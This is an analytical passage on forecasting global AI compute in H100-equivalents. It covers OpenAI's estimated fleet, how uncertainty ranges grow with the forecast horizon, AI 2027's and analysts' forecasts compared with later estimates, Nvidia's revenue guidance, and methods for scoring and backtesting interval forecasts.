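A rough hand calculation comes close to this median. With the typical overhead of 1.14, a Hopper provides 1 H100e for 1,453 watts and a GB200 provides 2.53 H100e for 2,090 watts. At 1.48 Hoppers per Blackwell, this gives about 945 H100e per megawatt, or 1.84 million H100e for 1,950 MW. The full model's estimate is lower, at least partly because it includes some older, less efficient A100s.

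The rule of squares also works here. Combining the power estimate's ratio of 1.59 with the equipment overhead's ratio of 1.35 gives 1.74, which is almost the whole simulated ratio, so the deployment lag seems to add little. Epoch AI attributes a range of 0.83 to 1.16 in compute per megawatt to the lag, but the overhead alone would produce 0.84 to 1.14.

The 10% chance that OpenAI meant total facility power strongly affects the lower end of the interval. If OpenAI confirmed that it meant IT power, the ratio would fall from 1.75 to roughly 1.5, which would improve this estimate more than better data on the lag would.

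Epoch AI checked the result against OpenAI's reported cloud spending of $6.8 billion in 2024 and $16.3 billion in 2025. It estimated the spending rate at the end of each year and divided that rate by the price of an H100e-hour.

| Method | End of 2024 (thousand H100e) | End of 2025 (thousand H100e) |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosed power | 384 (276 to 485) | 1,740 (1,250 to 2,190) |
| Cloud spending | 506 (297 to 773) | 1,640 (1,140 to 2,410) |

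The two methods' medians differ by 6% for 2025, but for 2024 the spending method gives a figure 32% higher than the power method, so the close agreement in 2025 may be partly luck. Epoch AI uses the power method because the spending method needs more assumptions to turn yearly totals into a rate on one date.

A forecaster could also combine the two estimates for 2025, giving more weight to the narrower one. If their errors were independent, the combined median would be 1.7 million and the ratio would fall to about 1.6. The ratio would be higher if the errors were positively correlated, for example because neither method correctly accounts for how OpenAI's fleet differs from what Nvidia sold.

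### How a range grows with the horizon

A forecast combines uncertainty about the current stock with uncertainty about its growth. Here we assume that the world stock is known to within a ratio of 1.3 and that yearly growth has a 90% interval from 2.0-fold to 3.1-fold, which allows for some slowdown from the 3.3-fold yearly growth since 2022. For one year's growth, the ratio of the interval's upper end to its lower end is 3.1 / 2.0 = 1.55.

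If each year's error is independent, the log-widths of the years add in squares. If the error persists, growth that is too low in the first year is too low by the same factor every year, and the widths of the years add directly. The starting error is independent of growth in both cases:

- independent errors after T years: w² = (ln 1.3)² + T × (ln 1.55)²
- persistent errors after T years: w² = (ln 1.3)² + T² × (ln 1.55)²

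| Years ahead | Ratio if yearly errors are independent | Ratio if they persist |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| 2 | 2.0 | 2.5 |
| 3 | 2.2 | 3.8 |
| 4 | 2.5 | 5.9 |

Assuming that errors are persistent rather than independent makes no difference in the first year, but by the fourth it more than doubles the ratio. A two-year forecast with persistent errors is as uncertain as a four-year forecast with independent ones.

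Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, derived a formula that contains both kinds of error. They assumed that the logarithm of a technology's cost changes by a constant amount each year plus a random shock. Their forecast error after τ years has two parts:

error = τ × (true growth rate − estimated growth rate) + sum of the yearly shocks

The variance of the forecast error is proportional to τ + τ²/m, where τ is the number of years forecast and m is the number of past yearly changes used to estimate the growth rate. The first term comes from accumulating shocks and the second from error in the estimated rate. The two terms are equal when the forecast reaches as far ahead as the data reach back. Epoch AI's estimates of total AI compute go back only to 2022, so the terms are about equal for a four-year forecast.

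Farmer and Lafond tested the approach on 53 technologies, including transistors, memory chips and solar panels. For each forecast, they fitted the model to the five yearly changes before a past date and compared its prediction with what happened. They made 6,391 forecasts this way, reaching up to 20 years ahead. The errors grew with the horizon roughly as the formula predicts when it allows for positive autocorrelation, meaning that a good or bad year tends to be followed by another of the same kind.

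Their formulas give values between the two extremes in the earlier table. The next table uses the same starting ratio of 1.3 and yearly ratio of 1.55.

| Assumption about growth | Ratio after four years |
|---|---|
| Independent shocks, average growth rate known | 2.5 |
| Independent shocks, growth rate estimated from four past changes | 3.6 |
| The same, and half of each year's shock recurs the next year | 4.7 |
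| One growth error that persists | 5.9 |

The second and third rows still treat the size of a typical shock as known. Estimating it from four changes as well would widen the range. The 53 technologies also differ from AI compute, since their data are mostly unit costs, while the stock of compute depends on how much companies buy. Still, the technologies that improved fastest also had the largest yearly shocks, which is a warning for AI. DNA sequencing was the extreme case for both.

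Errors in compute forecasts are likely to persist because supply takes time to change. In an essay on lead times, Epoch AI estimates that buying GPUs takes about half a year, building a data center one to two years, upgrading a chip factory about two, and building a new one four to five. If companies decide not to expand in 2026, they cannot make up for it in 2027, and capacity they have ordered will keep arriving for years even if the forecaster expected a slowdown.

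The essay also predicted the direction of the error, arguing that every tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to lead times. That would move a trillion-dollar OpenAI cluster from about 2030 to about 2035. OpenAI's spending hasn't slowed so far. Its president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, about three times its 2025 total, according to Epoch AI. Long lead times are better evidence that errors in forecast growth will persist than that growth will soon slow.

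### Three ranges from the same inputs

Assumptions about correlation can change a published range more than new data would. Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025), in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, estimated that the world would make between 7.4 million and 144 million AI chips in 2030. They combined a low starting volume with low growth, and a high starting volume with high growth:

- low: 2 million chips × 1.3⁵ = 7.4 million
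- high: 4.5 million chips × 2⁵ = 144 million

The ratio is 19. The growth rates came from Epoch AI's 2024 study, and the starting volumes reflect disagreement about how many H100s Nvidia had shipped. The higher starting volume seems to combine 0.5 million chips from 2023 with 4 million from 2024. Using only the 2024 figure would lower the top of the range to 128 million.

Pilz and colleagues do not present this as a 90% interval. They use it to check whether one supercomputer could contain 2 million chips in 2030, which would take between 1% and 27% of that year's production. A wide range is enough for that purpose. A forecaster who treated the same inputs as 90% intervals could get three quite different results:

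| Treatment of the inputs | Chips made in 2030 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Starting volume and growth fully correlated, growth error persists | 7.4 to 144 million | 19 |
| Starting volume independent of growth, growth error persists | 10 to 103 million | 10 |
| Everything independent, including each year's growth | 17 to 61 million | 3.5 |

The middle row seems most reasonable. An error in counting the H100s sold in 2024 has no obvious connection with how fast factories expand later, but there are strong reasons to expect growth errors to persist. These are counts of chips, so a forecast in H100e would also need a range for performance per chip.

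Epoch AI's 2024 study gives a similarly wide range. The study estimated that production would allow one company to use between 20 million and 400 million H100e for a single training run in 2030, a factor of 20. Ranges are comparable only if they have the same probability of containing the true value, and the study's chart of the limits uses 80% intervals. If this range is also an 80% interval, the corresponding 90% interval would span a factor of about 47, assuming a lognormal distribution.

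### Width expressed as time

A ratio is hard to picture, but a forecaster can convert it into time. If compute grows by a factor of G each year, the time it takes to grow from the low end of a range to the high end is:

years = ln(ratio) / ln(G)

At 3.3-fold growth, a ratio of 2.6 equals 0.96 / 1.19, or about 0.8 years.

| High-to-low ratio | Equivalent time at G = 3.3 | Equivalent time at G = 2.5 |
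|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 3 months | 3 months |
| 1.75 | 6 months | 7 months |
| 2.6 | 10 months | 13 months |
| 5.9 | 18 months | 23 months |

If compute grows 3.3-fold a year, a forecast of 100 million H100e for the end of 2027 with a ratio of 2.6 means that the world will probably reach that amount between early August 2027 and late May 2028. The range extends just under five months on either side of the forecast date, about twice the mean delay of 2.4 months for accelerators that eventually shipped. Correcting for the average delay is still worthwhile because it removes a bias, but it moves the forecast by less than the remaining uncertainty.

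The conversion assumes the growth rate is known. When the growth rate is the main uncertainty, the range of dates becomes lopsided. Compute takes about 4.0 years to increase 40-fold at 2.5-fold annual growth, 3.3 years at 3.1-fold, and 5.3 years at 2.0-fold. The slow case is therefore 1.3 years late, while the fast case is only 0.7 years early. Someone planning around a date should allow more time for delay than for early arrival.

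### Which input matters most

Which input matters most depends on the forecast horizon. The table below extends the two-year example to one and four years. It assumes that errors in units shipped and performance per unit persist, so their log-widths grow in proportion to time. The widths for ramp timing and deployment lag stay constant, because there is always a current generation that could be late and a recent batch of chips waiting to be installed. The inputs are independent, and the percentages are shares of the total variance.

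| Input | One year | Two years | Four years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Units shipped | 25% | 54% | 76% |
| H100e per unit | 4% | 8% | 11% |
| Timing of ramps | 47% | 25% | 9% |
| Deployment lag | 24% | 13% | 4% |
| Combined ratio | 2.0 | 2.6 | 4.9 |

Timing is the main source of uncertainty at one year, and the number of units is the main source at two and four years. Because a roadmap doesn't give volumes, it is most useful for a near-term forecast. For a four-year forecast, knowing every launch date and specification perfectly would reduce the ratio only from 4.9 to 4.2. The plans of memory makers, chip factories and investors would matter far more.

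The shares depend on the invented widths, but Epoch AI also found that an input's effect can change greatly over time in its forecast of how many AI models will be trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. When it varied one input at a time, the assumed number of models close in size to the largest one had a very large effect in the early years. By 2030 it hardly mattered, because even models well below the largest would exceed the threshold.

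In the same study, uncertainty in hardware efficiency and training time spanned a factor of 3 to 10, while uncertainty in investment spanned a factor of about 300 by 2030. The factor of 300 is hard to reconcile with the study's own scenarios, in which the largest cluster costs between $30 billion and $1 trillion, a factor of 33. Either way, investment is much less certain than hardware. Changing one input at a time can still understate the effect of investment, because a fall in investment would change several inputs together.

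### How many digits to report

The third significant figure in Epoch AI's median of 1.74 million H100e for OpenAI represents steps of 10,000, but the 90% interval is 940,000 wide. The same Epoch AI page also gives a different 90% interval, 1.24 to 2.17 million, perhaps because another run of the simulation used different random draws. Rounding to "about 1.7 million, with a 90% interval from 1.2 to 2.2 million" would lose no useful information.

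Rounding should add little error compared with the width of the range. Rounding to two significant figures changes a value by at most about 5%, which is negligible at any ratio in the tables above. Rounding to one figure can change it much more, for example from 1.4 million to 1 million. Two figures are sensible for a ratio below about 2. Above that, one figure is usually enough, with a second if the number begins with 1. For a ratio of 10 or more, the range should come first, because any single value is likely to mislead. Pilz and colleagues round their 2030 projections to 2 million chips and $200 billion to avoid implying precision.

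Rounding should come at the end of the calculation. Growth of "3.3-fold" a year could mean anything from 3.25 to 3.35, and over four years those rates multiply compute by 112 and 126. Reporting a factor of 118.6 therefore implies more precision than the growth rate supports.

Uncertainty also affects comparisons between companies. Epoch AI's median estimates for the end of 2025 are 1.74 million H100e for OpenAI and 1.58 million for Google DeepMind, a 10% lead for OpenAI, but DeepMind's interval runs from 1.01 to 2.55 million. If the errors are independent and roughly lognormal, the chance that OpenAI had more compute is only about 62%.

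A growth estimate can be more certain than either of the compute estimates behind it. The power method implies that OpenAI's compute grew about 4.5-fold during 2025, with a 90% interval of 3.0-fold to 6.7-fold if the errors in the two year-end estimates are independent. But if OpenAI's power figures include cooling, they presumably do so in both years, and that error cancels when the forecaster divides one estimate by the other. A shared error widens the range for a product but narrows it for a comparison over time, so a simulation should draw the error once and use the same value for both years.

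## How accurate have published compute forecasts been?

Comparing past forecasts with what happened is the way to learn whether a range is wide enough. This is difficult for AI compute because nobody publishes the true total, so forecasts have to be judged against other estimates.

### Errors in estimates of the past

The best check on such estimates is Huang's disclosure of Nvidia's shipments outside China through October 2025. Epoch AI's revenue model overestimated Hopper shipments by 7% (4.3 million against the disclosed 4 million) and underestimated Blackwell shipments by 15% (2.54 million against 3 million).

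Rounding can't explain the Blackwell gap, because Huang counted six million dies and the model implies about five million. Prices explain at most part of it. Epoch AI assumes $33,000 to $42,000 for a GB200 and $38,000 to $49,000 for a GB300. Even at the low end of both ranges, the model would give only about 2.9 million Blackwells.

Another possible cause is the split of revenue between chip generations. Huang put Hopper revenue at $100 billion, while Epoch AI's split implies about $126 billion. Roughly $18 billion of that gap would account for the 460,000 missing Blackwells. But Nvidia's comments on the split were fairly specific, which counts against this explanation. Epoch AI did not try to resolve the difference fully because the totals were already close.

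The two errors partly cancel when measured in H100e. At 2.5 H100e per Blackwell, the model's estimate is 10.7 million H100e, 7% below the 11.5 million from the disclosure. The gap would be smaller if the model missed some cheaper and slower variants, because these raise the unit count proportionally more than they raise total compute.

An error in the baseline causes the same percentage error in the forecast, because the forecaster multiplies the current stock by expected growth. At 3.3-fold annual growth, a baseline that is 7% too low makes the forecast predict each level of compute about three weeks too late, and one that is 15% too low makes it about seven weeks too late. Seven weeks is about two-thirds of the 2.4-month mean delay in the record of accelerators.

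Epoch AI is most confident in its Nvidia figures and least confident in those for Amazon's Trainium, but even the Nvidia figures have wide ranges. In January 2026, its 90% interval for A100 sales in the first quarter of 2022, almost four years earlier, was 113,000 to 191,000 units.

For the world total, the definition matters more than any of this. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put cumulative capacity at more than 15 million H100e in January 2026. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) gave about 20 million for chips sold by the end of 2025. The two figures are compatible, since the later article puts sales through the third quarter at about 16 million. It also estimates that about 16 million H100e were running at the end of the year if the deployment lag was one quarter, and 12 million if it was two. A forecast of "compute at the end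 of 2025" could therefore be right at 12, 16 or 20 million H100e, depending on the definition and the lag.

### AI 2027's forecast for 2025

Behind Dean's stock figures of 18 million H100e for the end of 2025, 40 million for 2026 and 100 million for 2027 is a growth rate with two parts:

- chip efficiency, meaning performance per area of silicon, grows 1.35-fold a year
- production, meaning the total area of AI chips made, grows 1.65-fold a year

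Together they give about 2.2-fold growth, which Dean rounds to 2.25.

The production rate already included a discount. TSMC planned to expand advanced packaging capacity 1.6-fold a year, and the memory maker SK Hynix expected demand to grow at the same rate. Both packaging and memory capacity had reportedly grown 2.5-fold in 2024, so Dean assumed they would double each year, faster than planned. Dean then divided by 1.2 because newer packaging and taller memory stacks are harder to make, which brought the rate close to the suppliers' 1.6-fold figure.

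The next table compares the forecast with Epoch AI's figures, in millions of H100e. Epoch AI estimates that the stock tripled during 2025 and that additions that year were 2.7 times those of 2024. The other values in the last column follow from these two ratios and the total of 20 million.

| | Dean | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|
| Stock, end of 2023 | 4 | 1.7 |
| Added in 2024 | 5 | 4.9 |
| Stock, end of 2024 | 8.5 | 6.7 |
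| Added in 2025 | 11 | 13.3 |
| Stock, end of 2025 | 18 | 20 |
| Growth of stock in 2025 | 2.1-fold | 3-fold |

Dean's forecast of 18 million is 10% below Epoch AI's estimate of 20 million, but the closeness is partly luck. Dean started from a larger stock and expected slower growth, and these differences offset each other. Applying Dean's growth rate to Epoch AI's starting stock would have given 14 million, 30% below Epoch AI's estimate.

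Some of the difference in the starting stock may come from old chips, because Epoch AI counts Nvidia's sales only from 2022. A smaller base also makes growth look faster. The amount added in 2025 is a better test because it doesn't depend on the starting stock, and it was about 20% larger than Dean expected.

The excess probably came from more silicon, not faster chips. By Dean's figures a Blackwell has about twice the die area of an H100. At 2.5 H100e per package, that makes 1.25 H100e for each H100-sized piece of silicon, close to the average of 1.22 that Dean expected for all chips made in 2025. (For these chips, Dean's 16-bit rates and Epoch AI's 8-bit rates give nearly the same H100e.)

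AI Futures Project, the organisation behind AI 2027, graded its own forecasts in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026). It rated compute growth "mostly on pace", with the largest single training run as a possible exception. Compute accounted for 7 of the 15 graded predictions. Progress averaged 75% of the predicted pace when all 15 predictions were weighted equally, but the published aggregate of about 65% is an average by category, which gives compute less weight.

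The pace of growth relative to a forecast, calculated here as the logarithm of actual growth divided by the logarithm of predicted growth, depends heavily on the baseline. With Dean's baseline of 8.5 million, the world's stock grew at 1.1 times the pace Dean predicted. With Epoch AI's baseline of 6.7 million, it grew at 1.5 times that pace.

### What a delay haircut would have done

The industry produced more compute in 2025 than Dean forecast, even though Blackwell's first production shipments were three to six months late. The recorded delays were equivalent to an average compute loss of 15%. Discounting Dean's 2025 forecast of 11 million by that amount would have lowered it to 9.4 million and increased its shortfall against Epoch AI's estimate from 17% to 30%.

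This is an imperfect test of the delay discount, because Dean wrote after the Blackwell delay was public and could already allow for it. It does show that discounting for delay can make a forecast worse when the volume assumption is too low, because ignoring delays raises the forecast and helps offset the low volume. The largest cloud companies increased their capital spending by about 70% in 2025, and suppliers found ways to meet much of that demand.

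Dean's figure of 18 million H100e does not support a 15% discount for late chips. It mainly counts produced chips, and converting it to running compute with a one-quarter deployment lag gives 14.9 million. That is already below the 16 million that were running under the same lag assumption, so a further discount would increase the error. Taking 15% off the original 18 million gives 15.3 million, which is close to 16 million only because the lag has been left out.

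The outcome for 2026 isn't known yet. In May, Epoch AI expected 70% growth in spending to mean roughly two- to threefold growth in computing capacity. Starting from 20 million, that gives 40 to 60 million H100e sold by the end of the year, so Dean's 40 million is at the bottom of the range. Nvidia reported that its data-center revenue in the quarter to October was up 110% from a year earlier, which makes the lower end less likely, although higher prices account for some of the increase.

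Spending is also ahead of Dean's forecast, which was $600 billion for AI data centers in 2026 and $1 trillion in 2027. Epoch AI expected AI capital spending to approach an annual rate of $1 trillion during 2026.

The stock would have to grow 2.2-fold a year from Epoch AI's 20 million to reach Dean's forecast of 100 million by the end of 2027. If it grew 2.5-fold a year, it would reach 125 million. About 5 million of Dean's 100 million depends on AI companies using their own AI to design specialised chips in 2027, which Dean expected to raise average efficiency from 2.2 to 2.4 times that of an H100.

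### The lower forecast for 2030

AI Futures Project's 2025 forecast also put global AI compute at 435 gigawatts (GW) in 2030, according to Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, a supplement to a separate scenario about Europe. *Compute Forecast* itself projects slower growth, in line with forthcoming work by AI Futures Project, and estimates about 370 GW for 2031. An earlier draft of the supplement attributed a new 2030 figure of 300 GW to AI Futures Project, a cut of 31%. That figure is second-hand, and the final version omits it, so it may have changed.

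Europe 2031 forecasts that annual growth in AI compute will fall from about 2.2-fold now to 1.25-fold by 2031. It attributes the slowdown to the supply chain, mainly to extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest features of advanced chips. It forecasts about 700 of these machines by 2031. In theory, they could produce chips for 780 to 870 GW of AI compute from 2026 onwards, or 390 to 430 GW if half of their capacity goes to AI.

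Dean had already expected limited wafer supply to slow growth in chip production to 25% a year after 2027. The 2025 forecast adds 33 GW in 2027. If annual additions then grow by only 25% a year, the total reaches about 220 GW at the end of 2030, about half the older figure of 435 GW. The older figure therefore seems to depend on faster expansion than Dean's text describes, or on chips that use much more power. Either way, the revision brings the forecast closer to Dean's argument about wafers.

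A lower gigawatt forecast for 2030 is consistent with the finding that compute beat the forecast in 2025, partly because the units differ. If the current 2.2-fold growth refers to power, and performance per watt keeps improving 1.28-fold a year, computing capacity grows 2.8-fold a year. That is close to the tripling Epoch AI found for 2025. China's share of world compute also depends on the unit. It is about 11.5% in gigawatts but only 5% in H100 equivalents, because China's chips are less efficient.

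Sources disagree even on the starting point in gigawatts. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) reported that the chips in Epoch AI's first estimate needed over 10 GW. Business Today's *Hidden AI cost* (2026) cited 29.6 GW from a Stanford University report that counted 17.1 million units. Structure Research's *AI Data Centre Capacity Forecast to Reach 150 GW by 2030* (July 2026) started from 2.3 GW.

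| Source of figure | Date | AI power |
|---|---|---|
| Structure Research | July 2026 | 2.3 GW |
| Epoch AI | January 2026 | Over 10 GW |
| Dean (forecast) | End of 2025 | 15 GW |
| Stanford | 2025 | 29.6 GW |
| Europe 2031 | Start of 2026 | About 30 GW |

Structure Research's 2.3 GW figure and the 30 GW baseline must cover different things. OpenAI alone used 1.9 GW at the end of 2025, so the 2.3 GW can't include all AI data centers. Structure Research's forecast of a 66-fold increase by 2030 would not make sense if applied to the 30 GW baseline.

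Dean's power figure may be further off than the H100e forecast. Dean's 15 GW for 18 million H100e at the end of 2025 implies about 830 watts per H100e. OpenAI's disclosed power and Epoch AI's estimate of OpenAI's chips imply about 1,090 watts, and at that rate 18 million H100e would have needed about 20 GW.

The forecasts for 2030 are no closer together. The International Energy Agency's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* projects that electricity use by AI-focused data centers will triple between 2025 and 2030, while a rise from 30 to 300 GW would be tenfold. The agency projects that all data centers will use 950 terawatt-hours in 2030, an average draw of about 108 GW. A 300 GW AI fleet running at half capacity would draw 150 GW.

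### Analysts' forecasts for Blackwell

In February 2025, a week before Nvidia's results, analysts disagreed about how much the slow start of the GB200 rack would matter. Saleem reported in *Here Is What Wall Street Analysts Are Forecasting About NVIDIA's GB200* that HSBC had cut its forecast for the fiscal year to January 2026 from 35,000 racks to 30,000. At 72 GPUs per rack, those 5,000 racks would have held 360,000 GPUs, or about 0.9 million H100 equivalents. But HSBC expected extra sales of B200 GPUs outside the racks to make up for the slower start.

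No public count of the racks shipped that year is available. Suppliers were making about 1,000 a week by August 2025. If they just held that rate until late January, they made about 25,000 racks in those months alone, so 30,000 for the year was plausible and 35,000 was possible.

Other forecasts from the same week are easier to check against Epoch AI's sales data and its figures for capital spending.

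| Analyst's firm | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| HSBC | Blackwell revenue of $5 billion in the quarter to January 2025 | $11 billion |
| HSBC | Blackwell revenue of $10 billion in the next quarter | Probably more than $20 billion |
| Baird | GB300 overtakes GB200 in the second half of 2026 | Blackwell Ultra had two-thirds of Blackwell sales by October 2025 |
| Oppenheimer | H200 makes up about 30% of Nvidia's 2025 sales | H100 and H200 together had 15–20% in the first half |
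| Oppenheimer | Cloud companies' capital spending rises 40% in 2025 | About 70% |

The second outcome follows from Blackwell's nearly 70% share of data-center compute revenue, which averaged $37 billion a quarter over the first nine months of that fiscal year.

All five forecasts underestimated either how fast the change to new chips would happen or how much would be spent on it. HSBC's first forecast is the most striking because the bank made it after the quarter had ended. Baird's analyst correctly predicted that customers would not skip the GB200, but expected its successor to take over about a year later than it did. After a visible delay, forecasters can easily assume that the next product will also be slow.

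The analysts were better at predicting that other products would make up for the rack shortage. KeyBanc's analyst expected B200 servers and Chinese demand for the H20, a reduced version of Hopper, to more than offset it. The US government then banned H20 exports in April, so the H20 served as a substitute for only about two months. The same analyst thought Nvidia recorded revenue when it shipped to manufacturers, before they had finished the racks. If so, revenue could beat a forecast while the amount of compute in operation fell short.

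### Nvidia's own guidance

Nvidia's revenue for the quarter to October 2026 was 7% above its guidance of $108 billion, well outside the 2% margin of error. For the next quarter, Nvidia expects $130 billion, plus or minus 3%. The average analyst forecast, according to Hindustan Times' *'We've got this'*, had been $125.3 billion, which is below the bottom of the new range.

The forecast for fiscal 2028, which runs to January 2028, is more useful for compute because it looks further ahead. In August it was 70% revenue growth, far above the 44%, or about $570 billion, that analysts had expected, Gerut reported. It rose to 75% in November, and Kress repeated that figure on 1 December despite new export controls, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia CFO Reaffirms 75% Fiscal 2028 Revenue-Growth Outlook After Huang's Return* (2026).

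The change from 70% to 75% growth understates the revision, because the base rose too. Gerut's estimate of $690 billion to $700 billion for fiscal 2028 implies a base of about $410 billion. Adding only the October quarter's excess over guidance raises the base to $418 billion, and 75% growth then gives about $730 billion. That is 5% above the August forecast, whereas the higher growth rate alone would have added only 3%.

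The accuracy of the year-ahead forecast can't be judged yet because fiscal 2028 has not begun, though Nvidia has raised the forecast and actual revenue has beaten one quarterly target. Huang said in August that supply allowed Nvidia to "confidently deliver 70%", which sounds more like an amount the company expects to exceed than a median. A forecaster who treats guidance as the middle of a distribution will probably be too low, but one completed comparison of guidance with results is not enough to estimate by how much.

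Differences in quarter length can also distort comparisons. Tom's Hardware noted that the quarter ending in January 2027 has an extra week. At the guided $130 billion, total revenue would be 12% higher than in the previous quarter, but revenue per week would be only about 4% higher.

Revenue guidance doesn't convert directly into compute either. Gerut quoted an investor who said Nvidia had been raising prices by about 15% to cover memory costs. If prices rise by that much and the chips don't improve, 75% more revenue means only 52% more compute. If compute per dollar improves by 30%, its historical yearly rate, the same revenue growth means 2.3 times as much compute. Dean forecasts that production will grow 2.4-fold in 2027, which is compatible with Nvidia's guidance only if the historical improvement continues.

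### How to score a range

Dean's single-value forecast of 18 million H100e was 10% below the number sold. That error doesn't show whether Dean was overconfident, because Dean never said how large an error to expect.

The first measure of forecasts given as ranges is coverage, the share of ranges that contain the outcome. A forecaster's 90% intervals should contain the outcome nine times out of ten. Coverage is informative only over many forecasts. With ten forecasts, a perfectly calibrated forecaster has a 7% chance that seven or fewer intervals contain the outcome, while a forecaster whose "90%" intervals have only a 70% chance of containing it has a 15% chance that nine or ten do.

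Coverage also rewards useless forecasts. Someone who always gives a range from 1 million to 1 billion H100e will score 100%. The interval score corrects this by adding the width of the range to a penalty for missing. For quantities that grow by multiplication, it makes sense to measure both in logarithms. For a 90% interval from l to u and an outcome x:

score = ln(u/l) + 20 × (miss)

The miss is ln(l/x) if the outcome is below the range, ln(x/u) if it is above, and zero otherwise. Lower scores are better. For other intervals the factor is 2/α, where α is the chance that the range misses, so it is 10 for an 80% interval.

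The factor of 20 makes honest reporting the best strategy, because a forecaster gets the best expected score by setting the ends of the range at the true 5th and 95th percentiles. Raising the upper end by a small amount always adds that amount to the penalty, but it removes 20 times as much whenever the outcome is above the range. Raising it therefore lowers the expected penalty until the chance of such an outcome falls to 1 in 20, which happens at the 95th percentile. The same argument puts the lower end at the 5th.

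Suppose Dean had put a 90% interval around 18 million. The table gives the interval's score for four ratios of its upper end to its lower end and the three possible outcomes at the end of 2025.

| Ratio | Range (million H100e) | 20 million sold | 16 million running | 12 million running |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 17.2–18.9 | 1.25 | 1.50 | 7.25 |
| 1.3 | 15.8–20.5 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 5.75 |
| 2 | 12.7–25.5 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.87 |
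| 4 | 9.0–36.0 | 1.39 | 1.39 | 1.39 |

A ratio of 1.3 scores best against the first two outcomes but badly against the third. The widest range contains every outcome, yet it scores worse than the narrow miss in the first column. Because the score can depend on the choice of definition, forecasters should specify the count and the source that will settle a forecast when they publish it.

The outcome is itself an estimate, so its uncertainty also affects how a forecast scores. If Epoch AI estimates the outcome at 20 million, a forecast range that ends at 19 million misses it, but the range would contain the true value if the estimate were 7% too high. One remedy is to draw the outcome many times from its own uncertainty interval, score the forecast against each draw, and average the scores.

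### Testing a method on the past

A forecaster without a published record can backtest their method by applying it to a past date and comparing the result with what happened. They may use only information that was public on that date, a rule that is easy to break by accident.

A delay haircut for a forecast made on 1 June 2024 could have drawn on only four of the 14 products in the accelerator record, because the rest had no outcome yet. The H100 and the MI300X were on time, the DGX H100 was three months late and Ponte Vecchio was 18 months late. (Intel had already moved Falcon Shores to 2025 but had not cancelled it.) The mean delay for these four was 5.3 months, compared with 2.4 months for the full record. If compute grows 3.3-fold a year, the average loss of compute was 27% for the four products and 15% for the full record. A backtest with the full record would therefore use a much milder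 haircut than the forecaster could have justified at the time.

Later corrections to the baseline data can also change how accurate a forecast appears. A simple benchmark is to assume that the stock will grow at the same rate as the year before. On Dean's figures, the stock grew from 4 to 8.5 million in 2024, and repeating that growth rate gives 18 million for the end of 2025, which is 10% too low. Dean's detailed model of packaging, memory and efficiency gave the same number. With the 2023 and 2024 figures implied by Epoch AI's 2026 estimates, the same benchmark gives about 26 million, which is 30% too high.

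Growth rates need the same care. Epoch AI's 3.3-fold rate covers the period since 2022, so a test on 2024 or 2025 that used it would rely partly on data from the years being forecast.

### How few ranges can be scored

None of the forecasts of total compute discussed above gave a range with a stated probability for a date that has already passed. Dean, the rack analysts and Structure Research gave single values. Nvidia gave a margin around its revenue forecast, and Pilz and colleagues gave a range for 2030, but neither stated a probability.

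Epoch AI has published more ranges than most, but its ranges for the future mostly concern 2030. For example, it forecasts that the largest training runs that year will draw 4 to 16 GW, which it calls likely in its summary without giving a probability. Its 90% intervals for AI companies' compute cover the past. According to Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used*, these intervals run from the 5th to the 95th percentile of Monte Carlo draws. They reflect only the uncertainties included in the model, and outsiders can test them only when a company discloses the true figure.

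The parts of a compute forecast are easier to score than the total. Launch dates, a new chip's revenue in its first quarters, final specifications and the capacity of individual sites are all settled within months, and companies disclose many of them. A forecaster who gave 90% intervals for ten such quantities every quarter would have 40 results after a year. These would provide less evidence than 40 independent results, because a good year for Nvidia or a memory shortage would affect many of them at once.
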